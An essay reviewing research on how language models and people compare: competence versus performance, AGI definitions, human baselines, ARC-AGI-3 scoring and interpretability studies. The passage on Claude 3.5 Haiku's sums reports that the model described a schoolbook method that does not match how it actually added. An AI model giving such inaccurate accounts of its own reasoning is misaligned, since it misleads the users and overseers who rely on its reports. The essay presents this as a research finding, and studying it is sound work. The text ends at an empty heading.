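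Babies can know more than their behaviour suggests. They drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated unsupported, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

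The distinction between competence and performance can also help confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but that might be only because they lack the right vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so it became more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence. Firestone wants researchers to make similar allowances when they compare people and machines. For instance, an image classifier that has to choose from a fixed list of labels can't label a picture a meaningless pattern.

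Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions, without mentioning knowledge. They complain that researchers often use the distinction between competence and performance to explain away a language model's successes, but hardly ever to explain its failures. One resulting bias, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack it, when the cause might be something else the test demanded.

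Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at making a verb agree with its noun across several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had no preparation. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

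The cause of failure can also be inside the network. Millière and Rathkopf cite the network that learned clock-face arithmetic. It still did badly on new sums for a while after finding a general method, because its previously memorized answers interfered.

Anyone can abuse this kind of defence by finding an excuse for every failure. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Language models did well on these puzzles but worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models did badly without running code, so the test didn't isolate analogy. This is a reasonable defence of the models' grasp of analogy but a poor one of their general capability, because people can count. Lampinen's defence was stronger because he removed the suspected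 obstacle, kept the grammar just as hard, and showed that the models then succeeded.

### Dismissing a method because it isn't ours

Mechanistic chauvinism, the other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, is the tendency to treat any substantial difference from the human strategy as evidence that a machine's solution lacks generality, even when the machine does as well as people. Suppose a model has learned to add any two numbers correctly, but by a different procedure from the one people use. A mechanistic chauvinist would deny that the model can really add. Millière and Rathkopf would look at whether the procedure works on new sums, since a stored list of answers would fail on those.

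They also warn against including hardware in the definition of an ability. If adding meant adding with neurons, a computer would fail by definition, and we could learn nothing by testing it. A related mistake is to compare machines with an exaggerated idea of what people can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", and it closely resembles what Papert called the superhuman human fallacy.

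Their standard of generality is right for the sufficiency claim, but it is demanding. Nobody can test a procedure on every possible input, and a machine can easily look general on the inputs researchers happened to choose.

### Success without the human competence

Other critics accept that a machine has succeeded but deny that its success reveals anything about human competence. Supporters of neural networks had argued that the networks' success at translation showed that human language doesn't depend on symbols and formal rules. One critic replies that networks now write correct Python too, so by the same reasoning, that programming language doesn't depend on symbols and formal rules either. But Python does depend on them, because people designed it that way, so the critic concludes that we can't infer the nature of human competence from a network's success.

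This is a good argument against inferring human psychology from how a machine works. But it doesn't support the critic's further conclusion that there is no good reason, only faith and marketing, to expect general intelligence from neural networks. The Python argument removes one reason for optimism, that networks succeed because they resemble human thought, but the networks still succeed. If a network can write correct Python without the human competence, then writing correct Python doesn't require that competence. The critic also says that networks do well where they have many examples to imitate and struggle at tasks like planning, where they have few. Tests could support or refute this claim because it is about what machines can do.

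In *Do submarines swim?*, Carchidi (2022) makes a similar argument about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four of five games in 2016. Carchidi draws on generativism, a school of thought associated with Chomsky, which holds that people are born with rich mental structures for particular abilities such as language. Many people insist that a child must learn language, though nobody supposes that a child learns to have an immune system. Chomsky calls this double standard methodological dualism. Carchidi argues that it leads people to underrate the human mind, so that they can't recognise what is distinctive about it, and that they then mistake AlphaGo's play for human-like strategy and assume developers could extend the same ability to everything else.

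Garry Kasparov provides an example of the first mistake. One of Deep Blue's moves in their 1997 match confounded him because he felt that only a human could have made it.

The second mistake concerns ability. The developers of AlphaGo Zero, a later version, wrote that it started as a blank slate, with "no knowledge of the domain beyond basic rules". Carchidi answers with Gary Marcus's list of what they had built in, which includes a technique for searching through moves and countermoves, a network layout suited to recognising patterns anywhere on the board, and methods for exploiting the board's symmetries. These are more specific to Go and similar games than anything a person is likely to be born with. Carchidi argues that a program with so much specialised structure can't be general, but that with less of it the program might not play Go as well.

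The dilemma is less severe than it looks. A successor, AlphaZero, did not use the built-in symmetries and still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero. The same method also learned chess and shogi, although the developers trained a separate network for each game. Carchidi explains well why a Go program can't do much else, but doesn't show that every machine faces the same trade-off. People have both specialised and general abilities, and Carchidi finds this puzzling too.

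### Decoys and the intractability theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious claim of this kind in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. They say that any AI systems people create in the short run are "at best decoys", which look like human cognition without capturing it. In a press release on EurekAlert!, the researchers compare AI models to tide tables, which predict the tides but don't explain them. This is a fair warning to psychologists, but a sailor can use the tables to decide when to leave the harbour without knowing what causes the tides.

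Van Rooij and colleagues also offer a proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. According to a report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij, the theorem is that without additional assumptions on the class of models, learning a model of human cognition from example data, even approximately, is NP-hard. In the proof, an imaginary engineer can draw examples of situations paired with human behaviour, and has to find a program of limited size that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance.

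A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also yield efficient methods for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. A method is efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*. With *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

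The theorem depends heavily on the phrase "without additional assumptions". A problem is NP-hard because of its worst cases. Finding the best delivery route is NP-hard in general, yet companies plan good routes every day. Human behaviour may likewise have regularities that make it much easier to learn than the worst case. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Guerzhoy, who also answered the octopus argument, objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the examples. He adds that any repair would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in biases that make some patterns easier for a particular learning system to learn. The gap seems serious, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn. Anyone who claims that enough data must eventually produce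 a human-level machine still needs to give a reason.

Kempt and Lavie instead point out that reasoning models can already correct their own mistakes, and conclude that the approach deserves to be taken seriously. This is consistent with the proof, which allows machines to succeed at many things, but it counts against using the word "decoy" to suggest that the machines can't do much. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, accepts the theorem but reads it as covering systems that behave like humans under all circumstances. General capability requires much less, because a machine can do people's work without doing it the way they would. This looser target may still be hard to learn.

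### What a difference does to a forecast

Forecasters of machine abilities should worry about a difference in mechanism because it may change how well an ability carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Someone who understands tides, for example, can say something about a new harbour, where a tide table made for another harbour is no use.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which the language model BERT read a short argument and chose which of two statements fitted it. One argument held that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose between the statements that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. It scored almost as well as people did. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" were clues to many of the correct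 answers. When they changed the questions to remove these clues, BERT did little better than guessing.

Suppose a machine and a person both score 90% on such a test, and a forecaster wants to know how the machine will do on new questions without the clues. If it uses a general method, it should score about 90% again, and if it relies on the clues, it should score about 50%. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely should expect 70%. Learning which method the machine uses would raise or lower the forecast by 20 points. But once the forecaster knows the method is general, learning that it differs from the human one would leave the forecast at 90%. A different method might even work better on new questions than ours, as the models' success with deeply nested sentences suggests.

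The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people get such forecasts wrong because they treat machines like people. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* explains his view that when a person does something intellectually difficult, we can reasonably assume they can do many other difficult things, but we can't assume this about a machine. We know from long experience which human abilities tend to go together, but we have to find out which abilities go together in each new kind of machine.

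As a rough guide, Mitchell and Krakauer expected large statistical models to do best on problems that draw on enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do best on problems with little knowledge but strong cause-and-effect relationships.

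## What is known about how the machines and people do the same tasks

Researchers can now change the activity inside a language model during a task and see what it writes next. Neuroscientists can do very little of this with people, so they rely mostly on brain scans, reading speeds, mistakes, and people's reports of their own thinking.

### How researchers trace a computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models. One of their findings is the two-step route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. They couldn't find this route by looking at the network's individual units, because a single unit tends to respond to several unrelated things. So they first trained a substitute network that approximately reproduces the model's activity using about 30 million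 "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Someone can label a feature by reading the passages that activate it, so a feature that is active in passages about Texas is labeled "Texas".

For each prompt, software then calculates how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer. The researchers discard the weak connections and group features with similar labels to produce a diagram of how the answer came about. The diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model, and they test it by changing the real model's activity. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. They also found signs that the model used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

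The method can miss a lot. It records where attention moved information from, but not why. When the model had to give the opposite of "small", one crucial step changed what the model attended to, so the diagram couldn't show it. The substitute also fails to reproduce some of the model's activity, and nobody can label what is left over. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are all successes, so they show that a model can work in a certain way, but not how often it does.

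### Sums and rhymes

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route uses rough sizes, and features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a total near 92. The other route uses only the last digits, and a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for totals that end in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

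When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. But the features behind its answer in this longer conversation were the same as before. Lindsey and colleagues say the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums by a separate process.

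The model doesn't add the way its own explanation describes, or the way schools teach. It is less clear that it adds differently from people. Like many people, it has memorised the sums of single digits. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in their head might well start from 36 plus 60, and the study didn't test any people. People, like the model, can give false accounts of their methods. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache make this comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of invited responses to a later Anthropic study. One of their examples is choice blindness. In a well-known experiment, people chose one of two photographs, the experimenter secretly handed them the other one, and many of them then explained why they had chosen it.

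The model also uses its addition features in text that doesn't look like a sum. One example is a citation of volume 36 of a scientific journal that began publishing around 1960. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active just before the model predicted the year of publication, apparently because 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised the answers to written sums.

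Rhyming is a good test of whether a model that writes one token at a time can also look ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", one model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model had not waited until the end of the second line to look for a rhyme. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, which helped to set up the comparison. When the researchers injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, it ended a couplet about boxes of books with pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

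The researchers found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the substitute network may have had no feature for the planned word. But even one clear case shows that a model that produces one token at a time can prepare for a later one. Many poets presumably also choose a rhyme before finishing the line, though this study did not examine poets.

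### A small workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) starts from global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. According to the theory, most of the brain's processing happens in specialised systems that work in parallel, outside awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many systems can use it and the person can report it. For instance, people don't notice how they parse a sentence, but they can keep its topic in mind, talk about it and reason from it. The theory has rivals. Gurnee and colleagues use it only to describe how information is used, and take no position on whether a model has experiences.

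Because people can report what is in their workspace, the researchers looked for activity that disposes a model to say a particular word, now or later. They calculated how a small change to the activity *h* in one layer would change the activity in the last layer, at the same position in the text or any later one. They then averaged the result over many positions and a thousand prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer, position *t′*) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*), where *t′* ≥ *t*

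Multiplying the current activity by *J* estimates its typical effect on the last layer. The model's final step then turns that estimate into a score for every token, which gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce. Averaging helps separate what the model could output in many situations from what influences its output in just one. The researchers call the method a Jacobian lens because a table of derivatives like *J* is called a Jacobian.

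Researchers gave models the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Dehaene and Naccache call this kind of experiment a dream for neuroscientists.

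Another experiment separated reasoning from routine processing. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its workspace. It then reported that the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when its task was to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. The results were similar for eight passages.

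The researchers next removed the ten strongest workspace patterns at each position in the text. Sonnet 4.5 judged grammar, classified the sentiment of a passage and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it failed nearly all the two-step questions when the removal was heaviest. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell less when it could write out its working, much as people can do longer sums on paper than in their heads.

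Instructions also affect the contents of the workspace much as they affect people's thoughts. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the workspace. People who try not to think of a white bear have trouble keeping it out of mind, and the model had the same problem. When the model was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when there was no instruction.

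All this makes a good case that the models, like people, use a small part of their activity for reporting and reasoning. But some of the comparison depends on a theory of people, and Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, list several differences:

- Loops between brain areas keep a thought active, while a model passes activity forward through its layers once for each token. The depth of the network and the text it has already written may partly make up for this.
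- People can hold about three or four items in working memory, while about 25 workspace patterns are active at once in the model. Many of these overlap, however, and a later analysis suggests about six separate ideas.
- In people, a faint stimulus tends either to enter the workspace fully or to fade. When the researchers blended two country names in the model's input, its middle layers settled sharply on one of them, but Dehaene and Naccache don't consider the parallel fully established.
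- The model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

The lens is also crude, because it can identify only concepts that have a single token and doesn't show how the concepts it lists are related. In one test of whether many different tasks could use the same swapped concept, 76 of 192 swaps worked. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, reports in the outside commentary that he reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. He is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory, but declines to judge whether it is like a global workspace. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, consider the case for a workspace inconclusive.

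### Guessing and reading

People are worse than language models at predicting the next token, the task the models train on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read part of a web page and guess the next token, showing them the right answer before they moved on to the following one. The players averaged 29% accuracy over 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 scored 56%. Even a model with about a thousandth as many parameters beat every player. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses did no better than the rest, so practice didn't seem to help much.

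Part of the gap comes from the tokens, since people aren't used to dividing text into word fragments. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. Players also had to name a single token, whereas models are trained to give a probability to every token. In a second experiment, people judged how likely one token was compared with another, and the researchers used these answers to estimate the probabilities people would give. People again did worse than fairly small models, but the calculation assumed that everyone has the same expectations about what comes next, which can't be quite right.

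When people read, they slow down at words they didn't expect. Psychologists measure this by tracking readers' eyes or by making them press a key to reveal each word. If a model's predictions resemble a reader's, the words to which the model gives a low probability should slow the reader down. Oh and Linzen (2025) explain in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that earlier language models fitted reading times better as they got better at predicting words. In studies from about 2022 onwards, this relationship reversed. The newer models predict words much better than readers do.

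Oh and Linzen attribute differences between how models and people predict text to two kinds of memory. Models learn so many facts in training, and retain them so well, that they can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo" when many readers can't. In one analysis, names were much more predictable for models than for people, especially for the larger models. Models also keep an exact record of the text they are given. When a passage is repeated, a model can predict the second occurrence almost perfectly, while people speed up less than they would if they remembered every word.

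This better memory also helps with grammar. Readers have trouble working out that the rat ate the malt in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt". They also stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Models have much less difficulty with such sentences, possibly because they can process several subjects or structures at once. When researchers limited a model's access to earlier words, its predictions usually fitted human reading times better. The evidence about long-term memory is weaker, because it comes mostly from correlations.

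The word prediction that Piper's reader insisted on is one of the better-established similarities between models and people, although people predict words less well than models do.

Language models get much more practice with language than people do. Oh and Linzen estimate that a typical English-speaking child has experienced no more than 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Developers usually count tokens, some of which are only parts of words, so the true ratio may be somewhat lower. The word counts also leave out what children learn from what they see, hear and do.

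Models can learn robust generalisations about language from 100 million words or fewer, as teams have shown in a yearly competition called the BabyLM Challenge. The vast training sets used for other models therefore seem to matter more for knowledge than for grammar. Nobody yet knows whether training a model on only as many words as a child encounters would also make its memory more like a human's.

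### Nonsense words and common answers

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the content words in ordinary passages with invented ones. They kept the word order, small grammatical words such as "the" and "with", and endings such as "-ing" and "-ed". They then asked language models to translate the result into English. In a passage from an unpublished text, "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", and a model translated this as "He dragged a spare chair".

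A sentence full of nonsense words could mean almost anything on its own, but a passage of such sentences restricts what each one can mean. One test replaced words with nonsense in a sports story published that day, so the model couldn't have seen the story in training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" meant 88 receptions for 884 yards and that the story was about American football. But it got the player's teams wrong and described seven years of relative mediocrity as "steady growth".

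Another test used a Reddit user's question about whether a kind of Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 produced a question about whether the flavouring MSG was safe to eat in the United States. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas restored just the word "Netherlands", the model produced a question about smoked beef from a Dutch supermarket and got nearly everything else right.

This is strong evidence against the idea that models can only repeat sequences they have seen. It is weaker evidence that they resemble people. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that the process is "a very human one", because people also use context to read blurred or misspelled words. But they report that people seem to do worse than models on the nonsense passages, and they don't know why. They score how similar 150 translated passages are in meaning to the originals, but leave the full results for a later publication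 and give no scores for people. People's mistakes on these passages might show whether they use the same clues as models.

The same reliance on likely text can cause a model to make mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode sentences with every letter shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding steps are the same for every sentence, so likely sentences should be no easier to decode than unlikely ones. GPT-4 got 51% right when the hidden sentence was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated such tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better overall but was still more accurate when the answer was more probable. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the o1 results don't show how much of this tendency remains in them.

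McCoy and colleagues predicted this weakness from the training objective, a rare case in which knowing that a model predicts the next token let someone foresee where it would fail. People may have a similar weakness. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas cite experiments in which nearly all adults could define an even number but often mistook numbers like 798 for odd ones. They knew the rule but were swayed by how typical the example looked. Researchers would have to give people and models the same ciphers to find out whether they make similar mistakes.

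### Predicting brains and choices

Some researchers compare a model's activity directly with a brain's. They record people's brain activity as those people read or listen to sentences, then run the same sentences through a model. They use some of the data to fit a formula that predicts the brain's response from the model's activity, and test it on the remaining sentences. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this with 43 models in *The neural architecture of language* (2021). On one set of brain scans, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the scans. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain responses.

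In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed that a formula can score highly at predicting brain activity without using anything about language. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings taken close together look alike. If one is used for fitting and another for testing, a formula based only on how close together the recordings are can do very well. Dividing the data into longer stretches avoids this particular problem.

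Even a flawless prediction wouldn't prove that the model and the brain share a procedure. Suppose one cash register adds in decimal and another adds in binary. When the binary register reads 1101, one can calculate the total on the decimal register:

(8 × 1) + (4 × 1) + (2 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 13

A researcher who compared enough readings would find the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 and could then predict the decimal register perfectly from the binary one. The prediction works because both registers hold the same total, even though they carry digits in different ways. Similarly, a brain and a model that process the same sentence will both contain information about its words and topic, whatever steps they take.

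Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described a model called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They built it by further training a version of Llama on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than ten million choices by more than 60,000 people. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data was not used in its training better than specialised psychological models did.

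Critics doubt that Centaur makes those choices in a human way. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall lists of 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to give one particular answer. A person would have followed the new instruction, but Centaur often still gave the answers that people had given to the original task. Centaur may still be useful for planning experiments, because it can suggest what people are likely to do. But researchers who want to use it to explain why people behave as they do first have to show that it responds to changes in the task as people do.

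### Likenesses, differences and undecided cases

Models do few tasks entirely as people do or entirely differently. A model can resemble people in one part of a task and differ in another, and how they compare in a third part may be unknown because nobody has made the right measurement.

| Task | Alike | Different | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | Both use memorised sums of single digits | The model does not carry digits as schools teach | Whether people also combine a rough total with an exact last digit |
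| Reasoning without speaking | A small part of the activity serves both report and reasoning | Loops keep thoughts active in the brain; activity in the model passes forward once per token | Whether the limits on capacity are alike |
| Reading | Both predict upcoming words | Models know more, forget less and train on far more text | Whether a model with a more human memory would predict as readers do |
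| Making sense of damaged text | Both use context to fill gaps | Models seem to recover more from nonsense words | Whether both use the same clues |
| Choosing in experiments | Centaur predicts many human choices | Centaur remembers far more digits | Whether it reaches its choices by similar steps |

Most of the undecided cases require giving people and models the same test, and Dehaene and Naccache suggest several. One comes from research on conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that one event predicts another. If the two events overlap, people can learn the connection without being aware of it, but if a second or two separates them, learning seems to require awareness. The Anthropic researchers tried a version in which the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river", with a varying number of distracting words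 in between. According to the commentary, preliminary results suggest that suppressing the model's workspace impairs its predictions when the gap is long, but not when the two words are next to each other.

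## What "the full range of human abilities" means and how it is tested

Even when people and machines take the same test, the result depends on which people took it and what the test leaves out. In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man defined AGI or named a test for it.

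### What each definition counts as success

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* mentions a loose definition of AGI as a machine that can match people at most tasks. This definition doesn't specify which people, which tasks, or how many tasks count as "most".

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser separates how many kinds of task a machine can attempt from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is better than any person at a narrow set of tasks. The first large language models were general, though barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas counts generality alone as AGI, saying that "we got AGI when we started to have language". A machine could meet his definition and still do nearly everything worse than people, so the definition is little help in judging the sufficiency claim.

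Other definitions also set a required level of performance. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet this definition and still be very bad at a large minority of jobs, or at unpaid activities such as following the plot of a film with a friend. The charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts.

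Google DeepMind's 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework grades breadth and level of ability separately, using non-physical tasks. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, and higher grades require the 90th or 99th percentile. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), the framework placed the leading language models of the time at Emerging and no deployed system at Competent. Competent is harder to reach than it sounds because the machine has to match people who can already translate on a translation task and people who know the law on a legal task, although nobody is skilled at everything.

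*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind framework, replaces the long list of tasks with ten abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tests to a system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then calculating what share of the people the system beats at each ability, regardless of how it does so.

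A system that beats the median adult on all ten abilities would be unusual among people rather than average. If the abilities were independent, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so the real share is higher, though still well below half. Burnell and colleagues have illustrated their method only with hypothetical systems, and they say that tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition have large gaps.

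*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". The definition excludes physical skills and doesn't require the combined expertise of every educated adult. The paper scores machines on ten equally weighted abilities, adapted from tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

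Critics object to adding the ten ability scores together. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that strength in one ability can hide a complete absence of another, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions could be generally intelligent. The objection is right about intermediate scores, since a machine could reach 90% with no long-term memory, and few employers would consider it nearly as useful as a human colleague. But Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, which a system cannot reach if it scores zero on any ability. Multiplying the scores instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, hiding the progress between them.

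Forecasters need criteria that anyone can check. The forecasting site Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a Turing test, solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, score as well as the top quarter of students on the SAT's math section, and explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The requirements of a harder Metaculus question include passing a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about a machine that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

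### One model, several verdicts

The AGI Society's comparison of Astra with past proposals for testing AGI is a useful starting point, though some of its evidence needs care. Its figures for the ARC-AGI-3 games match those of the organisation that ran the test. It reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but omits that this was true under only one of two test conditions. For Turing's game it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, although it also warns that Astra can't necessarily do everything that several systems can do between them. Many of its other figures come from OpenAI, which revised five published metrics after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

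| Definition | Which people set the standard | Physical tasks | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | None, since breadth is enough | No | Passes, as did much earlier models |
| OpenAI's charter | People in paid work | Not stated | Not shown |
| DeepMind's levels | Skilled adults, by percentile | No | At least Emerging; Competent not shown |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults who finished secondary school | Movement is one kind of output | Not shown |
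| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | No | Not shown |
| Metaculus, weaker question | Mostly fixed scores | No | Not shown in one system |
| Metaculus, harder question | Mostly fixed scores | Yes | Fails without a robot |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional in each occupation | No | Not shown |

"Not shown" doesn't mean Astra would fail. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores on their website only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Astra might do much better than either. A claim that AGI has arrived can be obviously right, obviously wrong or merely premature, depending on which row the speaker means.

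### Which people count as the baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test a machine takes. *VISTA* (2026) compares a model with people on three benchmarks, using a different kind of baseline for each. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline is the median first-time player among those who finish a level. For AI GameStore, a collection of games, it is the median score of players from a group of 106 people recruited online. For BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles, it is the average score of 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree. A chart that showed "human level" at the same height for all three would hide these differences.

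The choice of baseline can greatly change a machine's score. Suppose five people complete a level of a game in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 moves, someone who already knows the level needs 12, and a machine takes 30. ARC-AGI-3 divides the baseline number of moves by the machine's number and squares the result, with a maximum of 115% for a level.

| Baseline | Moves | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five | 34.8 | 115% |
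| Median of the five | 30 | 100% |
| Second best | 24 | 64% |
| Best | 20 | 44% |
| Someone who knows the level | 12 | 16% |

The machine plays identically in every row. ARC-AGI-3 itself first used the second-best of about ten players as its baseline, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch. The organisers later switched to the median, partly because one lucky choice early in a level could give a player an unbeatable count. The change barely affected the models of that time, which scored below 1%, but it matters much more for a machine that plays about as well as people.

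None of these baselines is right for every purpose. The median is reasonable for judging whether a machine could do what an ordinary adult can, but a hospital choosing between a machine and a radiologist needs to know how well radiologists perform.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 small video games for testing how efficiently a machine learns new skills. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. In each game the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal. The early levels are easy, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures so that general knowledge would help little. Nothing happens between turns,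 so a player can think for as long as they like.

Only moves that affect the game count towards the score. If the baseline for a level is *h* moves and the machine takes *a*, the score for that level is:

score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A machine that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of baseline moves to the machine's moves further lowers the score of a machine that tries everything until something works.

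Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose a machine matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many moves on levels 3 and 4, and never completes level 5. Its score for the game is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 4.75 / 15, or about 32%

The machine completed four of the five levels, but even perfect play on those four could not have earned it more than 10/15, or 67%. The total score is the average of the scores for all the games.

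### What "humans solve 100%" means

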